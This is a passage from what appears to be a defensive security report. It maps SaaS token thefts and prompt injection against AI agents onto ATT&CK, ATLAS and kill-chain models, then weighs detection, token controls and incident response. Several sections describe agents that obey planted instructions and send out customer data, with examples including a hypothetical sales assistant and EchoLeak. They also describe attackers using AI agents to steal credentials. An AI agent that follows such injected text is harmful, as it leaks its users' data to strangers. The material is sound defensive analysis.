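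| T1213.004, Customer Relationship Management Software | Collection | Takes customer data from a product such as Salesforce |

Separating the theft of a token from its use helps when two organisations are involved. In the Drift case, the theft (T1528) happened at Salesloft and the use (T1550.001) in the customers' tenants. Microsoft, however, lists the use of tokens from Salesloft and Gainsight as T1528 and places it under Initial Access. That placement fits the customer's experience well enough, since the intruder got in with the token. But a customer who reads "steal" in the technique's name may search its own systems for a theft that happened at the vendor.

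The tactic for T1550.001 is an awkward fit too. MITRE files its parent technique, which also covers stolen password hashes, under Lateral Movement. But for a Drift customer with no earlier intrusion, the stolen token gave the intruder initial access. It counts as lateral movement only if the intrusion is traced from Salesloft.

MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* warns that token misuse can be hard to detect, even for the service provider, because the calls may fit a legitimate workflow. MITRE's *Steal Application Access Token* covers both theft from storage and fake applications that ask for consent, which are quite different problems for defenders. Neither page lists the Drift or Klue thefts among its examples. MITRE builds the catalogue from public reports and updates it twice a year, so a missing example is weak evidence that a technique is rare.

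MITRE's *Cloud Application Integration* (2025) is a more recent addition, from March. It uses the telephone campaign as its example because the victims approved malicious applications. For customer databases, MITRE recommends deleting or archiving data that the company no longer needs. Deleting old support cases wouldn't keep an intruder out, but it would prevent the intruder from finding old passwords in them.

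MITRE also publishes a smaller matrix with only the techniques known to target SaaS. In version 19, this matrix has 12 tactics and omits Reconnaissance, Resource Development (ATT&CK's name for preparation) and Command and Control. Omitting Command and Control fits the token thefts, where the attacker needed no separate channel. But a reader who uses only the SaaS matrix could miss the search for vendors and the trial accounts in the telephone campaign, which the other two tactics cover. MITRE keeps both tactics in the full matrix.

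MITRE has also split the Defense Evasion tactic into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to the April edition of its *Updates* (2026). Deleting an export job, as the Drift intruder did at Cloudflare, used to fall under Defense Evasion. A security team comparing mappings from 2025 and 2026 therefore has to check which version each one uses.

ATT&CK 20 adds two different kinds of techniques, those that focus on AI and those that AI makes possible. Anthropic mapped the activity of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious use of its Claude models, and found examples under all 14 tactics that ATT&CK then had. Those people used AI to attack others, so the mapping provides little evidence of how well ATT&CK describes an attack carried out through the victim's own agent. Anthropic also selected accounts with enough detail to map, so the exercise couldn't show how much malicious use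 of AI falls outside ATT&CK.

### What MITRE ATLAS adds for agents

ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, separate from ATT&CK. The July release, *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, and the other two are specific to AI: gaining access to a model, and preparing an attack on it, for example by practising on a similar model.

ATLAS began as a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning models, and some of its definitions still reflect that. It describes persistence mainly in terms of poisoned training data and manipulated models. An attacker who plants instructions in the memory of Ruth's sales assistant changes neither. The Lateral Movement tactic, added in October 2025, is closer to her situation. Its description notes that agents are valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

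That autumn MITRE also added techniques specific to agents, listed in its *Updates* (2025). Some cover discovering an agent's configuration, including its tool definitions and the events that activate it. Others cover taking credentials from that configuration, collecting data through the agent's tools and sending data out through a tool call. In the example of the stranger's email to Ruth's assistant, this last technique occurs when the assistant mails the customer list.

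Many of the new entries grew out of an open catalogue of agent attacks by Zenity, which worked with MITRE to adapt them. Zenity sells security for agents, so it benefits when customers see agents as a distinct problem, but researchers have repeatedly demonstrated what the entries describe. ATLAS also gives each technique a maturity label to separate demonstrations from real attacks. For prompt injection against business software, this distinction matters more than the name of the tactic. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "Realized" means an attacker has used it in an actual incident.

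Neither ATLAS nor ATT&CK alone covers an attack like ForcedLeak. ATLAS has terms for the planted instructions and the agent's tool calls, while ATT&CK has the entry for customer data taken from Salesforce. Damianakis and Psounis found that ATLAS and the lists from NIST (the American standards institute) and OWASP (a software security non-profit) classify prompt injections by different criteria and share little beyond the split between direct and indirect injection. Two incident reports could therefore describe the same attack in terms that don't match.

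### The Unified Kill Chain and sequences made for SaaS

Paul Pols, a Dutch security specialist, published the Unified Kill Chain in 2017. It combines the Lockheed Martin model with ATT&CK into 18 phases in three groups: getting in, moving through the network, and achieving the objective and getting out. Attackers may skip or repeat phases.

Pols's model describes a theft through a vendor better than the 2011 model from Hutchins and colleagues, which follows an intrusion through a single pass. The Drift intruder got into Salesloft, moved through its systems and stole tokens, then started again in each customer's tenant. Pols also gives social engineering its own phase, which suits device-code phishing because deception is nearly the whole attack. Hutchins and colleagues treat deceiving a user as part of exploitation.

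Some of the 18 phases play only a small part in attacks on SaaS. Pivoting, for example, means sending traffic through a compromised machine to reach others that the attacker can't contact directly. A thief with a valid token rarely needs this, because the products are already on the internet. But an attacker who steers an agent does something similar. The stranger who emails Ruth can't query the customer database directly, so they use the assistant to do it.

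Practitioners have also written attack sequences specifically for SaaS. Schnackenburg's builds on work by Luke Jennings of Push Security, who published an open matrix of SaaS attack techniques. In Schnackenburg's version, execution means using automated workflows or programming interfaces, rather than running malware as it would on a laptop. Persistence can be as simple as a sharing link to a folder, which requires no token or account.

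Schnackenburg has carried out such cleanups. The old routine included ending the user's sessions, resetting the password, checking for added authentication methods and mail-forwarding rules, and reinstalling the computer. But an attacker with a few minutes in the user's list of applications could have left something in dozens of them, which that routine would miss.

Michal and colleagues go further in their 2024 Black Hat talk and remove phases. One slide shows an attack from before cloud services, with a foothold, remote control and many rounds of movement between machines. The SaaS version marks two of the steps "Skip" and a third, involving OAuth and API keys, "Often Skipped!" Logging in with valid credentials and moving data made up 70% of the activity they observed, while keeping a foothold made up 2%. They found that attackers often didn't need to keep one.

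These percentages probably refer to the 1.9 million alerts that the speakers analysed, though the slides don't define the percentages. If so, they measure what the detection rules of AppOmni, the speakers' employer, picked up. Since most SaaS products didn't log reconnaissance, a phase with few alerts could still be common. Of three timelines of attack activity in the talk, one shows attackers adding credentials to an application and giving a user a more powerful role. The other two contain no tactic labelled persistence.

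Still, the Drift, Gainsight and Klue thefts support the talk's main point. The intruders exported customers' data and, as far as anyone has reported, added nothing to the customers' tenants. The talk's prediction came a year before the Drift thefts, which counts in its favour.

### Are the older criticisms right?

People criticised the kill chain long before AI agents were connected to Salesforce, partly for assuming that attackers proceed in a straight line. Poston's *How to Use the MITRE ATT&CK® Framework* contrasts the kill chain's defined order with ATT&CK, where an attacker may skip tactics or return to them. The token thefts support this criticism, since the intruders alternated between exploring and exporting.

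But the argument for interrupting the chain requires each phase to be necessary, not a strict order. If an attacker can't succeed without a working token, revoking it at any point in the sequence stops the attack. If persistence is optional, even a perfect defence against new applications won't stop a thief who wants one copy of the data and finishes in a day. The 2011 model's main weakness here is that it treats all seven phases as necessary. ATT&CK avoids that error, but a defender still can't learn from an unordered list which techniques a particular attacker needs.

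Brodt and colleagues offer their promptware chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy", and they describe some stages, such as reconnaissance and remote control, as optional. They don't make evasion a separate stage, because attackers may hide at any point. They accept that the line between injecting a prompt and overcoming the model's restrictions is often unclear. Two analysts could therefore count different numbers of stages in the same attack, so the model is better for finding dependencies than for ranking attacks by length.

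Their last stage can also begin a conventional intrusion if the agent has tools that run code. The attacker may use the agent to install ordinary malware, and from then on the 2011 model fits again. This wouldn't apply to Ruth's assistant, which has no such tool.

The other common complaint, which Schnackenburg makes, is that the kill chain focuses too much on company networks and their perimeter. A business that uses only SaaS has no internal network to get into. Exabeam, which sells security monitoring, adds that the model describes little of what happens after a compromise and has no explicit place for insiders or supply chains.

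The criticism that the model neglects events after a compromise is somewhat unfair, as three of its seven phases come after exploitation, though the last ranges from reading one file to attacking another company. The criticism about supply chains is much stronger. Hutchins and colleagues wrote about one defender and one intruder, and their model has no place to record that exploitation at Klue was preparation for an attack on Huntress. The model's omission of insiders matters for agent steering, because an agent that follows a stranger's instructions already has an insider's access and doesn't need to break in.

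### Is the kill chain obsolete?

A contributed article in The Hacker News argues that a compromised agent lets an attacker skip the kill chain. The agent already has broad permissions, a record of where data is, and a legitimate reason to move that data between products. An attacker who takes it over inherits all of this at once. Security tools look for unusual behaviour, but the compromised agent is doing what it always does.

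The article promotes Reco, a company that sells tools for finding and monitoring agents in SaaS products, and ends with an invitation to request a demonstration. It calls the traditional model outdated and attributes it to Lockheed Martin, but the six stages it lists differ from the seven in Lockheed Martin's 2011 model. The list omits weaponization, delivery, and command and control, and adds privilege escalation.

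The argument still deserves serious consideration, and it is strongest for agent steering. Ruth's assistant would use its own token, from its usual address, to read records it reads every day. There would be no separate login or movement between machines to reveal the attacker.

It is weaker for token theft. A thief who copies a token doesn't get the agent's memory of where things are, which is why the intruder at Cloudflare spent days counting records and the one behind the Klue thefts made so many failed requests. The behaviour didn't always look normal either. Salesforce noticed the Gainsight thefts because the calls came from unfamiliar addresses.

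The phases still occur, but many of them happen at the vendor, where the customer can't see them. Before any Drift customer lost data, the intruder had spent months in Salesloft's systems, added an account there, and moved from its code to its cloud servers. Klue's intruder installed malicious code, much as the 2011 model describes. Obsidian Security makes a related distinction in its version of ATT&CK for SaaS. An attacker whose malware steals a password from a laptop has gained access to the laptop, but gains access to the SaaS product only by logging in with that password. A description of the attack that starts with the login will make it look as if there were no earlier phases.

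The main example in The Hacker News article also includes phases from the classic models. The example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to products such as Slack and Google Workspace. About 12% of the add-ons in its public marketplace were malicious. Attackers had to write those add-ons (weaponization) and put them where users would install them (delivery).

A small calculation shows what the move to the vendor does to the customer's chances. Suppose an attack has seven necessary steps, and defenders have an independent 20% chance of stopping each one. The attack then succeeds with probability:

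0.8^7 ≈ 21%

Now suppose that five of the steps happen at a vendor with a 5% chance of stopping each, and only two happen in the customer's tenant:

0.95^5 × 0.8^2 ≈ 50%

The chain is as long as before, but the attack is more than twice as likely to succeed. If the vendor stops nothing, the chance of success is 64%. These percentages are invented, and real steps aren't independent, since one valid token can make several of them look legitimate. But the example shows that the customer can have fewer chances to interrupt an attack even when the attacker has just as much to do, a distinction missing from the obsolescence argument.

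Planted instructions do remove much of the attacker's work. An attacker who knows the product may only need to write the text, send it and wait, and there may have been no earlier phases at a vendor. The kill chain is therefore likely to be less useful to a customer who worries mainly about prompt injection than to one who worries mainly about a breached vendor.

### Which models reveal a new place to interrupt an attack?

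A model is useful to a defender if it reveals a point of interruption that the others miss. By that test, the results are uneven:

| Model | Point of interruption it adds | Why the others miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 kill chain | The vendor's earlier failures | Its order makes an investigator ask what must have happened before the first login |
| ATT&CK | The time between the theft of a token and its use | It has separate entries for stealing and using |
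| ATLAS | The agent's configuration and outgoing tool calls | The other general models treat the attacker, not the agent, as the one who acts |
| Promptware chain | The agent's fetching of new instructions | It states what remote control of an agent depends on |
| Unified Kill Chain | None for these attacks | Its extra phases are already in ATT&CK |
| SaaS sequences | Sharing links and other leftovers that need no token | The 2011 model looks for a backdoor on a machine |
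| Reconnaissance, exploitation, persistence, expansion | None | They summarise the longer models |

The ATT&CK entry is most useful when an attacker waits before using stolen tokens. The Gainsight tokens were more than two years old when the attackers used them, and replacing them at any time before that would have made the stolen copies useless. At Klue, the attacker stole and used tokens on the same day, so the entry would have given the customers almost no benefit.

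According to Brodt and colleagues, remote control of an agent depends on both persistence and the agent fetching untrusted content from the internet. If an agent works only with internal records, a company can block it from fetching that content, even if it can't prevent every injection. The agent could still carry out the instructions in the first message, but the attacker couldn't send it more that way.

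The four phases are useful for describing how an attack unfolds but are a poor basis for planning a defence. They leave out data theft, which was the goal of most of the attackers, and the deletion of traces. A company that assigned one control to each phase could still have nothing to limit a large data export.

Analysts can also make a catalogue more useful by arranging its entries into paths. MITRE (2026) did this for incidents involving OpenClaw by mapping the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS, drawing the sequence of steps and looking for chokepoints, which are techniques that the attackers relied on. Blocking a step that several paths share stops all of them.

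The attackers in the four Salesforce campaigns got in through Salesloft's code repositories, old Gainsight tokens, an abandoned Klue credential and phone calls to employees. In all four, they then took customer records through Salesforce's ordinary interface (ATT&CK technique T1213.004). A limit on exports would therefore apply to every campaign, but it would come late, because by then the intruder can already read the data and earlier queries may have returned some of it, as they did at Cloudflare.

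## Where can defenders detect and interrupt the attack?

Monitoring prevents a theft only if someone can act before the attacker has copied the data. In the published cases, the time between the first use of a stolen token and the bulk export ranged from zero to almost four weeks. When that time was short, companies had to rely mostly on controls they had already set up.

### How much time did defenders have?

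| Case | From first use of a token to bulk export | From bulk export to detection | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, at Cloudflare (2025) | 4 days and 13 hours | At most 3 days for the vendor and platform; 6 days for Cloudflare | Vendor and platform |
| Gainsight (2025) | About 27 days after the attackers tested the tokens, or 2 days after their first trial export | About a day or less | Platform |
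| Klue (2026) | No delay in two of four tenants; 30 minutes and 6.5 hours in the others | Less than a day | Platform |
| Context.ai, at Vercel (2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Victim |

Cloudflare's timeline also includes a large retrieval of support cases only 21 hours after the first login, so defenders had less time than the table suggests.

In the three Salesforce cases, the vendor or Salesforce acted before any known victim did. Salesforce can notice an attack more easily because it receives the calls an application makes for all the customers that use it. It can see the same connector calling from a strange address in dozens of tenants, while each customer sees only some odd requests from an approved application. FINRA credits Klue with detecting its own breach on 12 June, but Salesforce warned Klue that day, so Klue may have found the intruder because of the warning. Vercel is the exception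 among the victims, since it told Context.ai about the stolen tokens.

An alarm about the export itself is useful only if the export is long. If data leaves at a steady rate for *d* hours and the company cuts off access after *r* hours, the share it saves is:

1 − *r*/*d*

In one Klue tenant the export ran for about 12 hours, so a company that reacted within an hour would have prevented about 92% of it. Cloudflare's main export took three minutes and 22 seconds. Nobody reads an alert, checks it and revokes a token that quickly, so Cloudflare would have had to react to the attacker's record counts in the previous days or let software cut the connection automatically. ReliaQuest, which employs McCabe and Feminella, sells such automatic responses and says they take seconds, but a false alarm would shut down a working integration just as quickly.

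The intruder no longer had access during the last three of Cloudflare's six days, but Cloudflare didn't yet know it had to search the stolen text for its own tokens.

### What do the logs show?

In the Salesforce thefts, most of the useful evidence was in the records of what applications did after tenants had approved them. Microsoft found that the common practice of monitoring for suspicious sign-ins, such as a login from an unusual country, often showed little because the intruders worked through these approved applications.

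| Phase | What a tenant's logs can show | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance before access | Failed calls, for example from tests of old tokens | Research on public websites |
| Exploitation | A known application calling from a new address | The theft at the vendor; an agent reading planted text |
| Reconnaissance after access | Requests for lists of record types, counts and tables the application can't read | Little that looks wrong if the attacker makes only a few calls |
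| Persistence | A new application, secret, device or sign-in method | Continued use of the original token; text in an agent's memory |
| Expansion | Logins to the company's other products | Searches of stolen data on the attacker's machine; logins at other companies |

In July 2026 Microsoft upgraded the connection between Salesforce and Defender for Cloud Apps, its product for monitoring SaaS. Defender now receives Salesforce events in near real time, along with the identity and scopes of the application behind them. It can raise an alert when a connected application calls from a new network address, accesses a type of record it hasn't used before, or uses a new endpoint (a part of the interface that handles one kind of request).

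All three alerts fit the known thefts. The Drift intruder used unfamiliar addresses. The Klue intruder requested everything it could access, which in one tenant meant more than 100 types of record. Cloudflare's main export went through Salesforce's bulk interface, which would have stood out if Drift didn't normally use it. But Microsoft designed the alerts after studying these campaigns, so the fit is little evidence of how well they will detect future thefts.

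The alerts depend on a record of normal activity, which an application connected last week doesn't have yet. They also take up staff time. If a company had 60 connected applications and each caused one false alarm a month, staff would have to examine 720 false alarms a year.

These detailed records cost extra. Microsoft's upgrade works for customers of Salesforce Shield Event Monitoring, a paid add-on to Salesforce, and Microsoft's announcement doesn't give the add-on's price. Defender needs its own licence. An ordinary Salesforce subscription includes a history of logins and settings changes, which may show that someone connected a new application but not which records it read. A company without the add-on could therefore notice persistence without being able to tell what data it had lost.

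Query volume is a cruder signal, and attackers can vary it. A limit on calls per minute would have caught the Klue intruder's 15-minute burst but perhaps not the slower copying, which McCabe and Feminella think was meant to blend in. The intruder's calls carried the default name of a common programming library, and Cloudflare lists several program names from the Drift thefts. These names are good search terms after an attack, but the caller chooses the name, so finding none of them doesn't rule out an intrusion.

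Published lists of attackers' addresses have a similar weakness and can also be wrong. Microsoft withdrew two addresses from its report after discovering they belonged to a researcher who studies such attacks. A company that had searched its logs for them might have reported a breach that never happened.

Detection also depends on how far back defenders search. Microsoft's sample searches cover one week of events, and Defender keeps raw data for at most 30 days. On the day Cloudflare received its notification, a one-week search would have found the main export but missed the first login, 11 days earlier. When Salesforce raised the alarm about Gainsight, the test of the old tokens was already 28 days in the past, so a customer with 30 days of logs would have had about two days left to find it. Storing logs for longer solves this but costs more, and even Gainsight's full year of logs didn't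 reach back to the original theft.

The attacker may also look at the company's monitoring. McCabe and Feminella were investigating an unverified report that the Klue intruder had queried one victim's detection tools. The query may have been part of a general search for anything reachable, but they advise companies to restrict access to those tools as strictly as access to customer data.

Logs are weakest against planted instructions, but they help more if they name the right person. Stevens warns that if an agent uses one service account for everything, every request to a product appears to come from the same caller, and the product has no record of which employee asked. In Stevens's design, the document and mail servers record the employee behind each request. If Ruth's sales assistant worked that way, an investigator could compare the export of a customer list with what Ruth had asked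 for that morning.

### Which controls stop which attack?

Most of the available controls protect tokens, so they do little against an attacker who leaves the token where it is and steers the agent:

| Control | Tokens stolen from a vendor | Approval won by deception | Instructions planted for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator approval | No effect on existing grants | Stops most employees' approvals | No effect |
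| Narrow scopes | Less to steal | Less to steal | Less for the agent to reach |
| Limits on network addresses | Block calls from the attacker's machines | Help only if they also cover new applications | No effect |
| Short lifetimes and single-use refresh tokens | Make old copies useless | Little effect | No effect |
| Tokens bound to a key | Make a copied token useless without the key | No effect | No effect |
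| Shared revocation signals | Faster cutoff once someone notices | Faster cutoff once someone notices | Little effect |
| Separating reading from acting | No effect | No effect | Stops the agent from completing the attack alone |

### Approval, scopes and network addresses

When employees can't connect an application themselves, an administrator sees the request before the application gets a token. This restriction would probably have stopped the fake Data Loader at companies where the caller reached an ordinary employee. It could also have kept Vercel's employee from choosing "Allow All" for Context.ai. It would not have protected Klue's customers, because an administrator had good reason to approve Klue.

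The main drawback of requiring approval is the time it takes. If 2,000 employees each request two new applications a year and a proper review takes half an hour, the reviews take 2,000 hours a year, about one full-time job. Approval is probably the most widely used control here, since Microsoft and Salesforce both made their default rules stricter in 2025.

Narrow scopes limit what an attacker can take, though they don't keep the attacker out. McCabe and Feminella point out that what the Klue intruder could read depended on how each customer had set up the integration. One tenant lost support cases and attachments, which a product for comparing competitors probably doesn't need. Cloudflare advises companies never to give a vendor an administrator's account. Following that advice would have reduced the intruder's access in any tenant where Klue's connection had one.

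Somebody has to work out which permissions each product needs, and the vendor may not support running it with fewer than it requests. Microsoft's upgrade helps with part of this by listing applications that have powerful permissions or have been idle for 90 days or more, and giving each a risk score from 0 to 100. Judging by the studies of Google and Microsoft apps, many apps do not have narrow scopes.

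Limits on network addresses would very likely have stopped the Gainsight thefts, where the calls came from unfamiliar addresses, and Gainsight has since added such limits. Their effectiveness depends on how narrow they are. Drift ran on AWS, and according to Cloudflare the intruder also used an AWS address until the day of the main export. A rule allowing only Drift's own addresses would have blocked the first login, while a rule allowing all of AWS would have let the intruder in until that last day, when they connected from a different hosting company.

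Address limits also fail against an attacker who can send traffic from an allowed address. Riley (2026), in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, describes a case in which traffic came from the victim's own addresses and so looked legitimate. The Klue intruder might have done the same from inside Klue. For customers, the main drawback is upkeep, because an integration stops working when its vendor moves to new servers without warning. It is unclear how many customers apply such limits. Cloudflare, FINRA's members and the other Klue and Drift victims can apply them only where the product offers the setting and the vendor's addresses are stable.

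### Token lifetimes and key binding

After its attack, Gainsight began to renew tokens every few hours and made each refresh token work only once. These changes would have made the file of 285 old tokens useless. Gainsight also added Proof Key for Code Exchange, which stops a thief from using an authorization code intercepted on its way back from the browser. That is a sensible precaution, but it would not have stopped this attack, because the attackers already had tokens and didn't need a code.

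Cloudflare now replaces the secrets of its Salesforce integrations every week. How much this helps depends on how quickly the attacker moves. A weekly replacement at a random time would have had a 65% chance of falling between the Drift intruder's first login and the main export, but only a 13% chance of falling between that login and the first large retrieval. For the Klue tenant where the export began after 30 minutes, the chance of a replacement before the export is about 0.3%.

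Even these figures hold only if the thief couldn't steal the replacement token. Mandiant dates the end of the Salesloft intrusion to 5 September, so the intruder may still have been able to reach new tokens for most of August. Frequent replacement therefore works best against old copies of tokens, as at Gainsight, and worst against an intruder still inside the vendor. Its main drawback is that it can break integrations. Salesforce's 2026 rules for partner applications should make the practice much more common.

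Key binding goes further, because a copied token stops being enough. Two internet standards describe how to do it:

- Under RFC 8705, from 2020, the application presents a certificate when it opens the encrypted connection. The token is tied to a fingerprint of that certificate, and the product checks that the two match.
- Under RFC 9449, from 2023, the application signs a short statement for every request, with the address it is calling, the time and a fingerprint of the token. The product checks the signature against the key that belongs to the token.

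In both cases the application proves it has a private key without sending the key. A thief who copied Gainsight's tokens but not the keys could not have used the tokens. The vendor has to store the key somewhere safer than the tokens, ideally in hardware that signs requests but never releases the key. At Klue, the intruder's code might still have got the service to sign requests, but the intruder would have had to keep working from inside Klue and would have lost access to every tenant when Klue shut the service down.

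For hosted agents like Ruth's, RFC 9449 binds access tokens, but not refresh tokens, to the key, because the vendor's application already proves its identity when it renews access. If the application uses an ordinary secret to do this, a thief who has both the secret and the refresh token can renew access with a new key. The vendor can prevent this by replacing the secret with a certificate or private key.

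Neither standard would have helped the victims of the telephone campaign or device-code phishing. In those attacks, the sign-in service issues the token to the attacker's own application, so the attacker would also hold the key.

Binding is harder to deploy than the other controls on tokens because the sign-in service, the product and the vendor's software all have to support the same method, so a customer can't add it alone. Adoption is most advanced in banking, where FAPI 2.0, a security profile for financial interfaces, requires one of the two methods. In the Salesforce thefts, the tokens worked from the attackers' own machines, so they evidently weren't bound.

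### Shared revocation signals

Revoking a token at one company doesn't alert others to the problem. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in, has published a Shared Signals Framework that lets services alert each other. One service sends another a signed message when, for example, it ends a user's session or a credential changes. The receiver then decides whether to end its own sessions or ask the user to sign in again.

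In the Drift case, Cloudflare's security systems could have received a signal about the revocation on 20 August, three days before the notification arrived. That would have been too late to protect the support cases, but Cloudflare could have started replacing the 104 tokens sooner.

A company can only send signals about thefts it knows of. In March 2026 Context.ai knew about an intruder on its servers but not about the stolen tokens, so it would have had nothing specific to send to Google. When it shut down the product, it could have revoked every token it held without needing any new standard. This would have protected Vercel unless the attacker had already used the token to get further in.

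Both companies have to build and maintain the connection, and if the receiving company reacts automatically to a mistaken signal, it will lock out its own staff. The framework's final version came out in September 2025, after the Drift thefts, so older integrations have to be updated before they can use it.

### Separating what an agent reads from what it can do

In Stevens's design, the agent can only propose an email, and sending it requires a token from the sign-in of the employee who approves it. Stevens chooses separately what authority the agent uses for each tool: the employee's rights for company documents, the agent's own identity for a fixed set of database tables, and the employee's account for an outside ticket system.

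With this arrangement, the stranger who emailed Ruth would not receive the customer list unless Ruth approved the message. The arrangement alone would not have stopped EchoLeak or GeminiJack, where the data left through a web address, not an outgoing email. The software would also have to stop the agent's answers from loading anything from outside addresses.

This control takes up the employee's time and attention. If Ruth's assistant drafts 60 messages a day and she spends 20 seconds on each, she spends 20 minutes a day on approvals, and by the fiftieth message she may be approving without reading. A company could require approval only for messages that go to new recipients or contain customer data, but it might misjudge which messages are harmless. Stevens writes for a consultancy and describes one design, not common practice. Ruth's employer couldn't add it to the sales assistant, because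 only the vendor can change how the product works.

### In what order should a victim respond?

A company that learns of a theft should revoke the affected grants, then replace any secrets the thief may have read, and then search for access the thief may have added.

Revocation comes first because it takes minutes and stops the copying. If the company replaced its secrets while the thief could still read the tenant, the thief might read the new ones too. McCabe and Feminella stress that the company has to revoke the refresh token, since the token may still work after a password change. FINRA also tells firms to end active sessions, which might otherwise last until an access token expires.

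Defenders should next replace the stolen secrets, because the thief can use them anywhere. Cloudflare searched the stolen text with tools that looked for known patterns and for strings too random to be ordinary writing, and it replaced each token as soon as it found it. If there are many secrets, defenders should start with the ones that give the most access. Ruth's employer would start with the supplier's administrator password, which gives access to 25 other companies, and would have to phone the supplier to get it changed.

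The search for added access comes last because it's slow and has no obvious end, but skipping it can undo the rest of the response. *Microsoft 365 Token-Replay Attacks Compromise 97 Accounts at 79 Organizations* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes attackers who registered 48 devices of their own in the victims' sign-in systems. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela et al., 2026) describes others who set up their own second authentication factor before going through files and mail. Nobody has reported such additions in customers' tenants after the Drift, Gainsight or Klue thefts, so the search is most urgent when the attacker has controlled an employee's account rather than only a vendor's token.

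If the search finds something, the company has to repeat the sequence for whatever the new access could reach. For an agent, the search should include its memory and the documents it reads.

One job can't wait its turn. Someone should copy the logs on the first day, before the oldest entries expire.

Cloudflare disconnected every integration, then disabled the Drift user account and revoked its remaining secrets. From 26 August, it reconnected services one at a time with new secrets. Disconnecting everything disrupts sales and support staff, who lose tools they use all day. Cloudflare did it without knowing whether any of the other integrations had a problem, which seems reasonable because the intruder had been looking for credentials.

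### Are attackers' AI tools shortening the intervals?

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its statement, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns frameworks that let AI agents find and exploit a target's weaknesses. Their developers intended them for testing an organisation's own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC considers the frameworks faster, more thorough and cheaper to run than human attackers without such tools, but found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploit. An attacker may now take minutes to find a forgotten key, such as Klue's credential from 2022, that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

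The size of the rise is unclear. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, as of 3 November, experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws. AI-assisted attacks could still have risen sharply from a low starting point without changing the overall total much.

Several companies have published times for individual attacks:

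- Google found that a suspected criminal used a team of AI agents, started from inside a victim's cloud systems, to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours, as Riley reports.
- An attacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of a cloud environment in about three hours, according to Anthropic's September threat report, which Saxton (2026), in *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin*, summarises.
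- At a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an agent with very basic instructions found and exploited a database flaw after 90 minutes. CrowdStrike's Eric Loui described the case, according to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

These are fast, but none is compared with how long a skilled person with ordinary scripts would have taken, and companies are more likely to publish their most striking cases. Only the developer token case resembles the attacks on SaaS, and that attacker targeted a cloud environment, not customer records.

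Anthropic's report also describes a criminal who planted instructions in an AI vendor's test environment to extract its working API keys, then used the same technique against roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. This is better evidence of criminal prompt injection than the advertisements on underground forums, though the criminal was after AI companies' keys, not business data in SaaS.

For stolen SaaS tokens, the interval could already be close to zero without AI. In two of the four Klue tenants, the export began at once, and the published accounts describe simple automated scripts. The Drift intruder was slower but spent most of the interval waiting. The events in Cloudflare's timeline fall into short bursts that total about six and a half minutes over four and a half days, though the true total is higher because the timeline doesn't list every query. An agent or a well-written script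 could have done the same work without pausing, leaving Cloudflare no time to react.

Google's analysts say that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). The NCSC also finds them noisy and easy to detect. Both expect this to change as the tools improve. Google reported in September that it had not seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets. By November it had found a framework that compared software before and after a security patch, wrote an exploit for the flaw and ran it without a person involved.

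Even an easily detected attack can succeed if the defender reacts slowly. In government and defence, a new detection rule can take weeks to go into use after an analyst writes it, according to Saxton. The delay comes from reviews, which are needed because a faulty rule can take down an important service. Handing the work to AI isn't yet a solution. David Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Outside help may also be hard to get. Some security firms are turning away clients because they can't keep up with the number of attacks, though others dispute that there is a general shortage (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*).
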